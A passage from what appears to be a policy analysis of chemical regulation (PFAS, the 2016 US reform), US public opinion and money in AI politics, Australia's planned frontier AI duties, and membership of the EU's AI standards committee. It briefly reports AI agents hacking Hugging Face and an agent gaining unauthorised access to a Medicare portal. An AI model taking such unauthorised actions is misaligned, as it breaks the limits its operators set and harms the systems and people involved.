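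The old law restricted so little that companies had little reason to want a stronger one. Then states began passing their own. Minnesota banned bisphenol A, an ingredient of hard plastic, from baby bottles in 2009, and about a dozen states did the same. Maine, Washington and California passed broader laws on chemicals in consumer products. Parents who didn't trust that the EPA had checked a product complained to retailers, and in 2013 Walmart told its suppliers to phase out about ten chemicals. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's main association, had published principles for a new federal law in 2009, partly to restore public confidence.

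A patchwork of state laws can lead a company to support a federal rule it would otherwise oppose. Suppose a strict federal rule would cost a plastics company $20 million, and each state with its own rule costs it $3 million in separate stock, labels and tests. If two states have such rules, the company pays $6 million and opposes the federal rule. If ten do, it pays $30 million and would prefer the federal rule, provided that it replaces the state rules. If the federal rule only added to them, the company would pay $50 million. The company's support therefore depends on federal override of state law, known as pre-emption. Companies that face differing state AI laws can make the same calculation. A company may also want a pre-emptive federal rule before ten states have acted, if it expects them to.

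Congress passed the reform in 2016, with a House vote of 403 to 12. The new law removed the "least burdensome" requirement. The EPA must now judge whether a chemical is dangerous without considering cost, though it still considers cost when choosing how to respond. The agency can order tests much more easily, has deadlines for reviewing old chemicals, and must reach a decision on each new chemical before a company can sell it.

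In return, once the EPA has restricted a chemical or found that it poses no unreasonable risk, states generally can't restrict it for the same uses and risks. They also can't impose new restrictions on a high-priority chemical while the EPA studies it, which can leave the chemical without any federal restriction for up to about three years. Senator Barbara Boxer of California and several state attorneys general fought these terms and got them narrowed. States kept the restrictions they already had in April 2016, and they can still make companies disclose what is in their products. If the EPA misses its deadline, states can act again, so a slow federal review can expose companies to new state restrictions.

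The new law has produced results slowly. In March 2024 the EPA banned the only type of asbestos still imported, but gave some factories up to 12 years to stop using it. By the start of 2025 it had finished rules for five of the first ten chemicals it reviewed. The new administration said in June 2025 that it would reconsider the asbestos ban, then dropped the idea a month later. That September it proposed to judge each use of a chemical separately, which would make it easier to clear some uses of a dangerous chemical. The law let the EPA charge companies for reviews for only ten years, so Congress had a reason to reopen it in 2026. That January, House Republicans released a draft that would ease the approval of new chemicals. Companies have already received their side of the bargain, and they would keep it under a weaker review process.

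### How zero became 4 parts per trillion

PFAS are synthetic chemicals that repel water and grease and withstand heat. People call them "forever chemicals" because their strong carbon-fluorine bonds mean they hardly break down. According to the European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026), about 10,000 PFAS exist, and companies make and use more than 1,400 of them. The two best-studied are PFOA, once used to make Teflon, and PFOS, once used in stain repellents and firefighting foam.

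In April 2024 the EPA limited PFOA and PFOS to 4 parts per trillion each in drinking water, roughly four drops in 20 Olympic swimming pools. It first had to set a health goal for each chemical without considering cost. It concluded that both probably cause cancer and that no dose was known to be safe, so it followed its usual policy and set the goals at zero.

Nobody can enforce a limit of zero, because a laboratory can only report that it found nothing above the lowest amount it can measure. Congress had required the EPA to set the legal limit as close to the goal as is feasible, taking cost into account. Carbon filters and similar treatments can bring both chemicals below 4 parts per trillion, so the obstacle to a lower limit was measurement. The EPA had already used 4 parts per trillion as the reporting level in a national testing programme. It chooses such levels so that at least three-quarters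 of laboratories can be expected to come within 50% of the true value.

The limit therefore depends on a judgement about what counts as a reliable measurement. The EPA would have set it higher if it had wanted nearly every laboratory to come within 20%, and lower if it had relied on the best laboratories. Some can measure 2 parts per trillion, a level the EPA uses to decide how often a utility has to test. A limit based on toxicology alone would have been far lower. In 2022 the EPA had advised that lifetime exposure to PFOA should stay below 0.004 parts per trillion, a thousandth of the later limit.

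The EPA considered cost last. It estimated that the rule would cost about $1.5 billion a year and bring measurable health benefits worth about the same. A limit of 10 parts per trillion would have cost roughly a third as much, but the agency chose 4 because it expected further benefits that it couldn't put a price on, such as fewer cases of other illnesses linked to PFAS. Consultants for the American Water Works Association, which represents water utilities, put the cost at more than twice the EPA's estimate.

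Whether water meets the limit also depends on how the average is calculated. A utility tests four times a year and averages the results, counting any result below 4 as zero. Results of 3.9, 3.9, 3.9 and 12 average 5.9, which is over the limit. Under the rule they become 0, 0, 0 and 12, which average 3, so the water passes. The EPA chose this rule because it didn't trust measurements below 4, but probably few of the people who celebrated the new limit knew about it.

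Congress set the principle behind these limits in a general law on drinking water, and EPA scientists, not chemical companies, worked out the numbers using methods that any competent laboratory can repeat. This makes drinking water different from industries in which only the manufacturer can run the test.

### What the EPA has kept, delayed and dropped

The 2024 rule also set limits of 10 parts per trillion each for three other PFAS: PFHxS, PFNA and GenX, a replacement for PFOA (Jones, 2026, *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards*). A separate limit applied to mixtures of these three with a fourth chemical, PFBS. A utility divides the amount of each chemical by its own health-based level and adds the results, and a total clearly above 1 breaks the limit. Water with 8 parts per trillion each of PFHxS and PFNA would meet both individual limits but fail the mixture limit, because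 its total would be 0.8 plus 0.8, or 1.6.

In May 2026 the EPA proposed to keep the limits for PFOA and PFOS but let utilities ask for two more years to meet them, until 2031. According to the EPA's *Proposed PFOA and PFOS Compliance Extension Rule* (2026), many utilities need the time to test their water, raise money and build treatment plants. That is plausible for a small town, though people would drink water that exceeds the limits for two more years. A second proposal would drop the other three limits and the mixture rule. Willson (2026) reported in *Dems ask EPA to reconsider 'forever chemicals' rollback* that 26 Senate Democrats asked the agency to withdraw it. Jones found that neither proposal was final by 21 November.

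A clause that Congress added to American drinking water law in 1996 makes it hard to loosen a limit, because any revision has to protect people at least as well as the old version. The EPA has therefore argued that it made a procedural mistake in adopting the four standards it wants to drop, which would mean that they were never valid. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*, the EPA asked judges in September 2025 to strike down the four standards immediately, in a lawsuit that utilities and industry had brought to overturn them. The judges refused in January 2026, because the case was "not so clear as to warrant summary action", and heard full arguments that September. The four limits have survived for now.

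### Europe's general restriction

The European Union is trying to restrict all PFAS together, so that companies can't replace one with a close relative. Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden, Denmark and Norway proposed this under REACH in January 2023. Linklaters' *Revision of EU PFAS restriction proposal* describes their first version as a near-total ban with far fewer exemptions than the current draft. ERA's *ECHA receives more than 5 600 comments to PFAS restriction proposal* reports that more than 4,400 organisations, companies and individuals then sent comments. The five countries revised the proposal in 2025, adding exemptions and an option to let some uses continue under controls.

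The consultation probably did lead to many of these exemptions, since companies know better than officials whether a pacemaker works without PFAS. The comments also led the five countries to add eight sectors, including printing and explosives, to the 14 they had studied. According to the National Law Review, ECHA's committees did not examine the extra sectors one by one because that would have taken them well past 2026. Wagner's theory of information capture would predict this effect from such a large volume of comments. Even so, a company takes a risk by keeping quiet. Linklaters' *EU universal PFAS restriction process enters its decisive phase* warned clients that the committee on costs might fill gaps in the data with broad, precautionary rules.

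White & Case's *Europe’s PFAS restriction proposal is moving forward* compares the very different conclusions of ECHA's two committees. The risk committee decided in March 2026 that no reliably safe level of exposure exists, so any release adds to the danger. It recommended a ban after 18 months and supported sector-specific exemptions only for protective equipment. The socio-economic committee, which weighs costs against benefits, backed a ban with many more exemptions. Weizman (2026) reported in *EU shouldn’t ban forever chemicals just yet, watchdog says* that medical devices, heat pumps, air conditioners and car parts could keep using PFAS for a time.

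Most exemptions would last five or 12 years beyond the first 18 months. If the ban takes effect in 2027, a 12-year exemption would run until about 2040. The socio-economic committee accepted these periods as practical but noted that the countries had chosen them "rather arbitrarily", in White & Case's summary. Industry lost some arguments. Both committees refused to leave fluoropolymers, the plastics used in non-stick pans, out of the ban, and the socio-economic committee saw no case for a permanent exemption for PFAS in medicines and pesticides.

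Under the European proposal, a product would count as containing PFAS if it had more than 25 parts per billion of any one PFAS, 250 parts per billion of several combined, or 50 parts per million in total. White & Case reports that laboratories may not yet be able to measure some PFAS at 25 parts per billion. The EPA raised its limit to a level laboratories could measure, while the European drafters hope that laboratories will become able to measure theirs. Until they can, a company might break the rule without anyone being able to prove it.

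The socio-economic committee adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*, and Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) forecasts the legislation for early 2027. The Commission will then have to choose between the committees' recommendations. Enforcement may matter as much as that choice, since the European Court of Auditors found that a third of member states carry out no checks on existing PFAS restrictions.

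### What made concern last

PFAS have stayed on the political agenda for more than 20 years without a single dramatic disaster, in large part because of lawsuits. Residents near a DuPont factory in West Virginia sued in 2001, and the settlement paid for three epidemiologists, approved by both sides, to study about 69,000 people. By 2012 they had reported probable links between PFOA and six diseases, including kidney cancer. Neither side could easily dismiss the results, and the EPA later used research from this population. According to 9fin's *Forever chemicals*, more than 15,000 PFAS lawsuits were pending together in American federal courts at the start of 2026. Lawyers who work for a share of the damages have a concentrated interest in the subject, which partly solves Olson's collective action problem.

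Independent laboratories let people find out what is in their water. Scientists from North Carolina State University and the EPA found GenX in the Cape Fear River, and a local newspaper made it a public scandal in 2017. According to *EPA withdraws environmental guidelines designed to stop PFAS from entering drinking water* (Weston, 2026), about one in three people in North Carolina drink contaminated water. Residents don't need to understand toxicology to ask why their water tested at 12 when the limit is 4.

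States have kept regulating PFAS when the federal government has lost interest. New Jersey and several other states set drinking water limits before the EPA did, and Maine and Minnesota have passed laws to phase out most products with added PFAS. The 2016 bargain hasn't stopped them, because the EPA has not put PFAS as a group through the kind of review that overrides state law. Retailers can move faster than legislators. Home Depot and Lowe's stopped buying carpets treated with PFAS around 2019. But retailers have little influence over what a factory puts into a river, and they can quietly reverse their decisions.

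These sources of pressure all depend on continued measurement. PBS News' *Trump administration stalled a survey of PFAS in wastewater* (September 2026) cites two former EPA officials who said the administration had stalled a study of which industries discharge PFAS. Delaying a survey doesn't require the public proposal and hearing, or bring the probable lawsuit, that cancelling a limit would have involved. Without the results, the EPA will struggle to write limits for the factories responsible.

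## Polls, lobbying records and expert interviews on AI

Public concern about AI safety reaches politicians mostly through opinion polls, because people can't check at home whether an AI model would help someone make a pathogen. People who live beside a polluted river, by contrast, can send their water to a laboratory and take the result to a newspaper. Companies have lobbyists and election money, and American law requires them to disclose part of what they spend on both.

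### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

The poll question closest to standards is in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which found that 86% of American adults would require AI developers to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% would not. The "even if" matters because people more readily support safety measures when no drawback is mentioned. The pollsters interviewed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

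Other pollsters got similarly lopsided answers. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) covers a University of Southern California survey, and *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) covers one for Fox News. In *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), Verasight asked about particular safety measures.

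| Poll | Date (2026) | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Require independent safety standards, even if they slow development? | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| AP-NORC (Labow) | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too quickly, too slowly or at the right pace? | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly |
| USC (Millman) | October | 2,980 Americans | Is the government doing too little to regulate AI? | 76% too little |
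| Verasight | Published July | 1,690 adults | Independent review of the most powerful systems before release? | 89% support |
| Fox News (Balara) | Published May | Registered voters | How urgent is it for the government to address AI regulation? | 40% extremely, 37% very |

Republicans support regulation less than Democrats do, but 68% of them told the Californian researchers that the government does too little, as did 73% of daily AI users.

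Poll results on AI regulation vary considerably with the wording of the question. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction while safeguards are put in place. As described, the pause covers both development and construction, so some of the 63% may have wanted only to stop data centres. The Quinnipiac University Poll gave people four options for the pace of development. Only 30% chose to stop building powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. Campaigners and industry lobbyists could therefore make opposite claims about whether most Americans want a pause, and each could truthfully cite a poll.

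Offering a middle option also affects poll results. In the spring, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 citizens about new data centres in their area and found 49% opposed, 21% in favour and 30% neutral. In March, Quinnipiac had found 65% opposed to one in their community, according to Claims Journal. Few Americans probably changed their minds between the two surveys, but some people with no strong view will say "oppose" if they aren't offered "neutral".

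Mentioning China also lowers support for strict rules, though it doesn't reverse it. In March, the Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether it was riskier to let companies develop AI with limited regulation or to impose strict rules that might let a country like China take the lead. Limited regulation was the bigger risk for 43%, strict rules were for 33%, and 23% weren't sure. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters surveyed a month later favored stricter regulation even if the United States might lose its lead. Industry therefore has a good reason to bring up China, even if it can't expect the argument to persuade most voters.

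Some polls come from advocacy groups. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. Few people would want a dangerous machine without an off switch, so the result is weak evidence of what voters would give up to get one.

### Where AI ranks among voters' worries

People can support a rule without caring much about it. In September 2026, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had run for Congress on AI safety and lost, launched a campaign group that commissioned a poll of 1,502 registered voters. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI came last on a list of 13 issues the voters said they cared about. The result is more credible because the group would presumably have preferred a different one.

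Attention to AI risk surged that September after people resigned from AI companies and issued public warnings. Claims Journal also points to a series of security breaches, including one in July in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By the end of September, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac they were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

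Yet the surge seems to have changed people's opinions less than the amount of news coverage would suggest. In late September 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which the Quinnipiac University Poll describes as little changed since March. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten voters already favoured careful development in December 2025, before anyone resigned. In September politicians instead had to talk about the subject more, and the White House had a voluntary accord with the companies before the end of the month. Culpepper's theory of quiet politics would predict some response of this kind, since the theory depends on how much attention an issue gets, not on whether opinions change.

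In the midterm elections on 3 November, about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026). That left roughly three in ten for all other issues combined, including AI.

Data centres were a major factor in how over half of voters voted, though not the most important one, according to *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026). Most opponents of data centres voted for Democrats, but this does not show a large effect, because most Republicans also opposed having a data centre nearby and still voted mainly for Republicans. Ballot measures are better evidence because they let people vote on one subject without changing party. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 such measures, according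 to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

Those 40 votes should not be counted as votes for safety standards. A data centre is a large building at a known site, and it may raise its neighbours' electricity bills, so they have a much bigger personal stake in it than in how a developer tests for sandbagging. Nobody has put a testing protocol on a ballot, and there is little direct evidence that concern about one changed any votes in November.

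### What a poll can't settle about a test

If pollsters asked whether evaluators should have 20 or 30 days with a model, people would answer, but some may have no real opinion on the question. In a well-known experiment in the late 1970s, the political scientist George Bishop and colleagues asked residents of Cincinnati about a fictitious Public Affairs Act, and about a third gave an opinion.

Even if most people sincerely support "independent safety standards", that support settles little about what the standards should require. One rule might let a company hire an auditor to spend five days repeating the company's own test. Another might require a government laboratory to test the model for two months against a pass mark that officials published in advance. A politician could honestly describe either rule as what 86% of Americans asked for, although the first might miss most of the dangers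 that the second would find.

Polls give some guidance on who should write the details. Voters in battleground areas overwhelmingly favoured a test designed by the government, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*. In the Verasight survey, 43% thought that rules drafted by industry mainly benefit the companies, and only 9% thought they mainly protect the public. People don't want to leave the whole matter to scientists either. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that Americans would give science 57% of the attention in policy debates and public values 42%. A committee that treats setting a threshold as purely technical would give those values no attention.

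If the public has no view on the details of AI policy, more public attention might even make those details worse. *Seductive Salience* makes roughly this argument, saying that once an AI issue becomes prominent, politicians attach it to whatever they were already campaigning about, and the policy becomes less precise. Leicht would therefore keep safety rules for the most advanced models out of public debate for now and let experts from industry and the safety movement work out a compromise.

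Leicht's diagnosis is more convincing than the remedy. Leicht observes that public pressure works best at stopping things, as with the proposals in Congress to block state AI laws. Country musicians and people worried about human extinction opposed them for different reasons, and didn't need to agree on an alternative. The SEC study found that ordinary investors also had more success in getting provisions dropped than in shaping them. But if attention stays low, companies have less reason to compromise. Leicht argues that they will compromise anyway to avoid something worse later, but this is true only if they believe that the public will eventually get angry.

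### Australia after the Medicare incident

An AI incident in Australia led to a plan for regulation in about five months. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced on 10 November that developers of the most sophisticated models would face mandatory duties. By comparison, the ban on E. coli in ground beef came 20 months after the Jack in the Box outbreak.

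There are six duties. Developers would have to:

- keep security controls throughout development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- submit their models to independent evaluation
- tell the government quickly about significant incidents
- publish their safety and security frameworks
- update their practices as standards change

A new regulator would be able to impose penalties. Until now, the country has relied mainly on voluntary guidance for AI safety.

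The Medicare incident was probably the main reason for the safety duties, which followed a rapid review of the incident. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It had already set up an Office of AI in July to develop mandatory standards, so the incident may have hastened a rule that was coming anyway, but that office was to start with data centres and copyright.

The government has promised legislation for early 2027. Mills notes that the thresholds, scope and penalties are all unsettled, and that there was no bill text when Albanese spoke. Voters can tell from the announcement that someone independent will evaluate the models, but not who will qualify as independent, what they will measure or what happens to a model that fails. Officials will decide those points over the next few months, when the Medicare portal will probably be in the news much less often, so companies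 that want a mild test have good reason to wait until then to ask for it.

### Election money on both sides

American companies and their executives can give unlimited sums to super PACs, committees that can spend without limit on elections if they don't coordinate with a candidate. AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to Stan.

Most of the money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave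 it $1 million, and that the company has given millions more to an associated non-profit on condition that the money isn't spent on elections.

Their biggest fight was over Bores, who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a law on the safety of advanced AI, and was running in a Democratic primary in June. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge, working from federal records, puts the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores came second, even though the side that wanted stricter rules had spent nearly twice as much as its opponents. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

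Leading the Future therefore defeated the candidate, but it did not clearly defeat his policy. Its spending may still discourage other legislators from writing similar bills, since they now know that doing so could lose them an election.

Both networks then became more careful. Sledge counted $50.7 million of spending in the primaries, and found in late October that only 5% of the networks' direct spending in the general election had gone to contested races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on that election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

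Safe seats make a super PAC look more powerful than it is. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that served as a model for the AI networks. Fairshake advertised a win rate of about 92%. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Backing a certain winner doesn't change who sits in Congress, though it may make the winner more willing to talk to the donor.

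This money can affect whether Congress passes a safety law and whether that law overrides state laws. It has much less direct effect on how many days a test should last, because Congress seldom decides such details.

### What lobbying records leave out

Lobbying is more likely than public concern to shape the details of AI safety standards. OpenAI reported $1.76 million of federal lobbying in 2024, nearly seven times its figure for 2023, while Anthropic reported $720,000. These figures are two years old but indicate the scale of spending. Leading the Future spent more than four times OpenAI's 2024 lobbying total on defeating one candidate.

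Lobbying is more important than the comparison suggests, because persuading an official who already wants technical help costs much less than persuading several hundred thousand voters by television.

American lobbying disclosures also leave out much of companies' work on technical rules. A company reports how much it spent, which subjects and bills it lobbied on and which parts of government it contacted, but it doesn't have to say what it asked for. An employee who spends less than a fifth of their time on lobbying generally doesn't count as a lobbyist. Written comments in a public consultation don't count as lobbying contacts, and neither does sitting on a private standards committee, so an engineer could persuade a committee to weaken a test without the company having to report it.

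### What policy experts and critics have seen

Interviews can reveal influence that disclosure forms don't record. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024) asked 17 AI policy experts how industry was influencing American policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or steering what officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, such as lobbying, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. Nine mentioned information management, in which companies control what officials learn about the technology. The experts worried most that industry would get weak rules or none, or rules that stressed some goals at the expense of others.

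These counts measure how many experts noticed a method, not how well it worked. Agenda-setting is easy to notice because anyone can see what a hearing is about. An expert has to know what officials weren't told to notice information management, so nine out of 17 may be an underestimate. The interviews also predate the AI super PACs, and the experts might well rank the methods differently now.

The high count for agenda-setting shows that the experts saw industry influence from the start. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the public decides whether there is a rule and industry decides the details. The September surge and the Medicare incident suggest that events can take control of the agenda away from companies, at least for a few months, but companies remain active the rest of the time.

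Abeba Birhane and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common kinds were influence over public debate and attempts to get round existing law, for instance on privacy or copyright. The arguments that most often accompanied them were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. The national interest argument is close to the China argument, which seems to reduce support for strict rules in polls.

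The study is a useful catalogue, but a poor measure of how often capture happens. Journalists write about scandals and rarely cover meetings about sampling methods, so the details of technical rules will hardly appear in the count. The definition is also broad enough to include companies that broke copyright law, even though they haven't necessarily influenced a regulator. Few of the 249 instances could meet Carpenter's standard of proof, which requires evidence that the industry moved a particular rule away from the public interest.

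In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge (2025) contend that companies can use safety technology itself to keep regulators away. Some techniques help a company avoid an existing law. A company that trains a model on synthetic data, for example, can claim that privacy rules don't apply. Other techniques help change what regulators ask for. A developer might publish its own safety evaluation, and an agency with few engineers might adopt it because it is the only one available. The developer's model would already pass, and the developer would know the test's weaknesses better than anyone.

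Yew and Judge analyze incentives, so they don't show how often this happens. Their argument also gives critics grounds to suspect every safety measure a company takes, including the good ones. But a company that published no evaluations would hardly deserve more trust. It makes more sense to ask whether outsiders can run the test themselves, change it and publish a bad result. If the company resists that, Yew and Judge's suspicion looks much more reasonable.

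### Who speaks for the public?

AI companies disagree with one another about regulation, so the contest over AI isn't simply between the public and industry. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's president gave money to networks that fought on opposite sides of the same primary. But this split over whether to regulate is weak evidence that the companies will also disagree about who should write the tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are together planning an industry body to coordinate testing before release, according to Austin.

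Some companies also ask for regulation. Claims Journal reports that Amodei has called for stricter safeguards and promised to slow the development of the most advanced models. Stigler would suspect a plan to burden smaller rivals, and he could be right, but slowing down also has a downside for Anthropic. Amodei may want strict rules because they would benefit the public, Anthropic, or both, and his speeches aren't enough to tell which. A better test would be whether Anthropic supports a rule that would cost it more than its competitors.

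The more serious objection is that the safety movement's own organisations are small, expert and dependent on a few donors. Leicht points out that they are well funded and well connected in Washington, so comparing them with scrappy charities fighting the tobacco industry is misleading. Public First, the main election network on their side, has significant backing from an AI developer. One would expect this from Jack Walker's research on patrons, because most citizens won't fund such organisations and someone else has to.

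Groups that want mandatory standards are much closer to public opinion in polls on the broad direction of policy than Leading the Future is, and their funding doesn't make their proposals wrong. But their priorities differ somewhat from the public's. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents doing harm on their own. About eight in ten adults want the government to prioritize both keeping AI under human control and protecting workers, according to Labow. Safety groups have spent years on human control and much less time on protecting workers.

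Groups of every kind tend to interpret polls as supporting their own views. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) told lawmakers in April that voters in both parties overwhelmingly oppose AI's development. Yet the University of Wisconsin–Madison found that almost half of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its benefits, and Claims Journal reported that 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China. Most people seem to want AI to be properly checked rather than to oppose it outright.

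People have little confidence in anyone else who might speak for them. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Labow reports that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, a larger share than trusted either party. On data centres, Millman reports that 71% of Americans didn't trust big technology companies at all to act in society's interest, and 59% said the same of the national government. A rule that moves the test from companies to an agency would probably be popular without making people trust the agency.

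One way to find out what the public would accept is to choose a few hundred people at random, let them question engineers and campaigners for several days, and then ask how long a delay they would tolerate for a given reduction in risk. Their answers would be better informed than those in an ordinary poll and harder for a donor to influence. The results would still depend on who wrote the briefing papers and on whether anyone could estimate how much risk an extra week of testing removes.

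## Who sits on the European committees that write AI standards

Consumer groups and trade unions have seats but no votes on the European committee that turns the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems into technical requirements. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up the committee, Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), in 2021. High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or helps run a power grid. General-purpose models have a separate code of practice.

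### From the Act to a published standard

The Act requires the risk remaining in a high-risk system to be "acceptable", but does not specify how much risk that is. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. It issued an amended request in 2025, after the Act had passed.

Harmonised standards used to deal mainly with product safety. A toy standard can specify how hard a tester should pull on a teddy bear's eye. It is much harder to specify how far a hiring tool's rejection rates for men and women may differ, because the answer depends on what people consider fair. Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, two French academics, have pointed out that the AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards as evidence that a product respects fundamental rights.

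Experts in JTC 21's five working groups negotiate the text of each standard until they reach a consensus. National standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR, comment on the drafts and later vote on them. The Commission then checks the finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act only after that reference is published. Companies assess their own compliance for most high-risk systems, so the standard is often the most detailed check on what they do.

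| Stage | Who decides | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission | EU-funded consumer, union, environmental and small-business groups give their views |
| Drafting | Working group experts, by consensus | Join through a national body or an accredited organisation, then propose text and object |
| Public enquiry | National bodies vote | Anyone in a member country can comment |
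| Formal vote | National bodies | Try to influence the national position beforehand |
| Assessment | The Commission | Nothing formal |
| After publication | The Commission rules on objections | Ask a government or the European Parliament to object |

Seven European Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers without a vote, according to the Commission's February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions. The Commission says it can't interfere in the technical content of a standard that follows the proper procedure and covers the Act's requirements. It still has considerable influence, because a standard it refuses to publish has no legal effect. In late 2025 it told the drafters of the cybersecurity standard what they would have to improve, and they began rewriting the whole document, according to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s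 *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

### What taking part costs

The public enquiry is the cheapest way to take part. CEN (2025) reported that all its national bodies give drafts to anyone who asks, and that 31 of them (91%) have a website for comments. But by the time the enquiry opens, the experts have usually been arguing about the text for a year or more, and they are reluctant to reopen it.

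Joining earlier takes much more time and money. Most people have to join a national standards body, which may charge a fee, and experts usually pay for their own travel. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC said that attending meetings while collecting trade unions' feedback was a full-time job. An expert from another non-profit waited nine months for access to the documents. Both spoke to Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying.

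Suppose a charity assigns half of a €70,000 post to one of the committee's five working groups and spends €5,000 a year on travel. Following that one group would cost it €40,000 a year. At the same rate, a company with €10 billion in annual revenue could follow all five for €200,000 a year, or 0.002% of its revenue.

The EU tries to reduce this disadvantage with grants. According to the Commission's reply, these average €1.37 million a year for ANEC, which represents consumers, €833,000 for the environmental group ECOS, and €366,000 for ETUC. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, received €1.65 million. The grants cover standards of every kind, from toys to lifts, so only part of the money goes to AI.

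The grants have funded active participation as well as attendance. Small Business Standards leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk management and quality management. ANEC has experts in all five groups. ETUC leads a task group on widening participation, while ECOS seems mostly to observe.

ANEC has also found a private patron, the European AI & Society Fund, much as one would expect from Jack Walker's research on citizen groups. ETUC reported in June 2025 that ANEC had used the fund's money to train nine consumer specialists from eight countries to join the national committees that follow JTC 21. That was probably a good use of the money, because those committees decide how each country votes.

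### Counting the members

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct forbids participants from revealing who else attended a meeting. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (January 2025) therefore compiled a list by searching LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, and added people whom others had described as members and a few from conference biographies.

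Of the 143 people identified on the committees, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. Companies and consultancies therefore had six people for each one from civil society, compared with the ratio of 25 to one that campaigners counted at Codex food meetings around 1990.

More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, most of which seemed to have sent one person each. Nearly a quarter worked for American firms and were concentrated in a few companies, with four each from Microsoft and IBM and two from Amazon. The Chinese company Huawei also had four.

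Shortly before publication, the European Commission answered the group's questions in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025). It said that the committee had more than 200 registered experts. It accepted that industry was in the majority, which it considered natural for such technical work, but said that civil society had clearly more experts here than on other safety laws, for which it gave no figures. Standards bodies have historically had so few civil society members that JTC 21 could easily exceed the average and still have very few.

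If the committee had exactly 200 members, the researchers missed 57 of them. Companies and consultancies would then make up between 39% and 68% of the committee, depending on how many of the missing members worked for them. The 55% figure may be somewhat too high, because a consultant who sells advice on the AI Act has more reason than a civil servant to advertise a seat on JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory, however, saw no reason to expect bias in who mentions the committee online.

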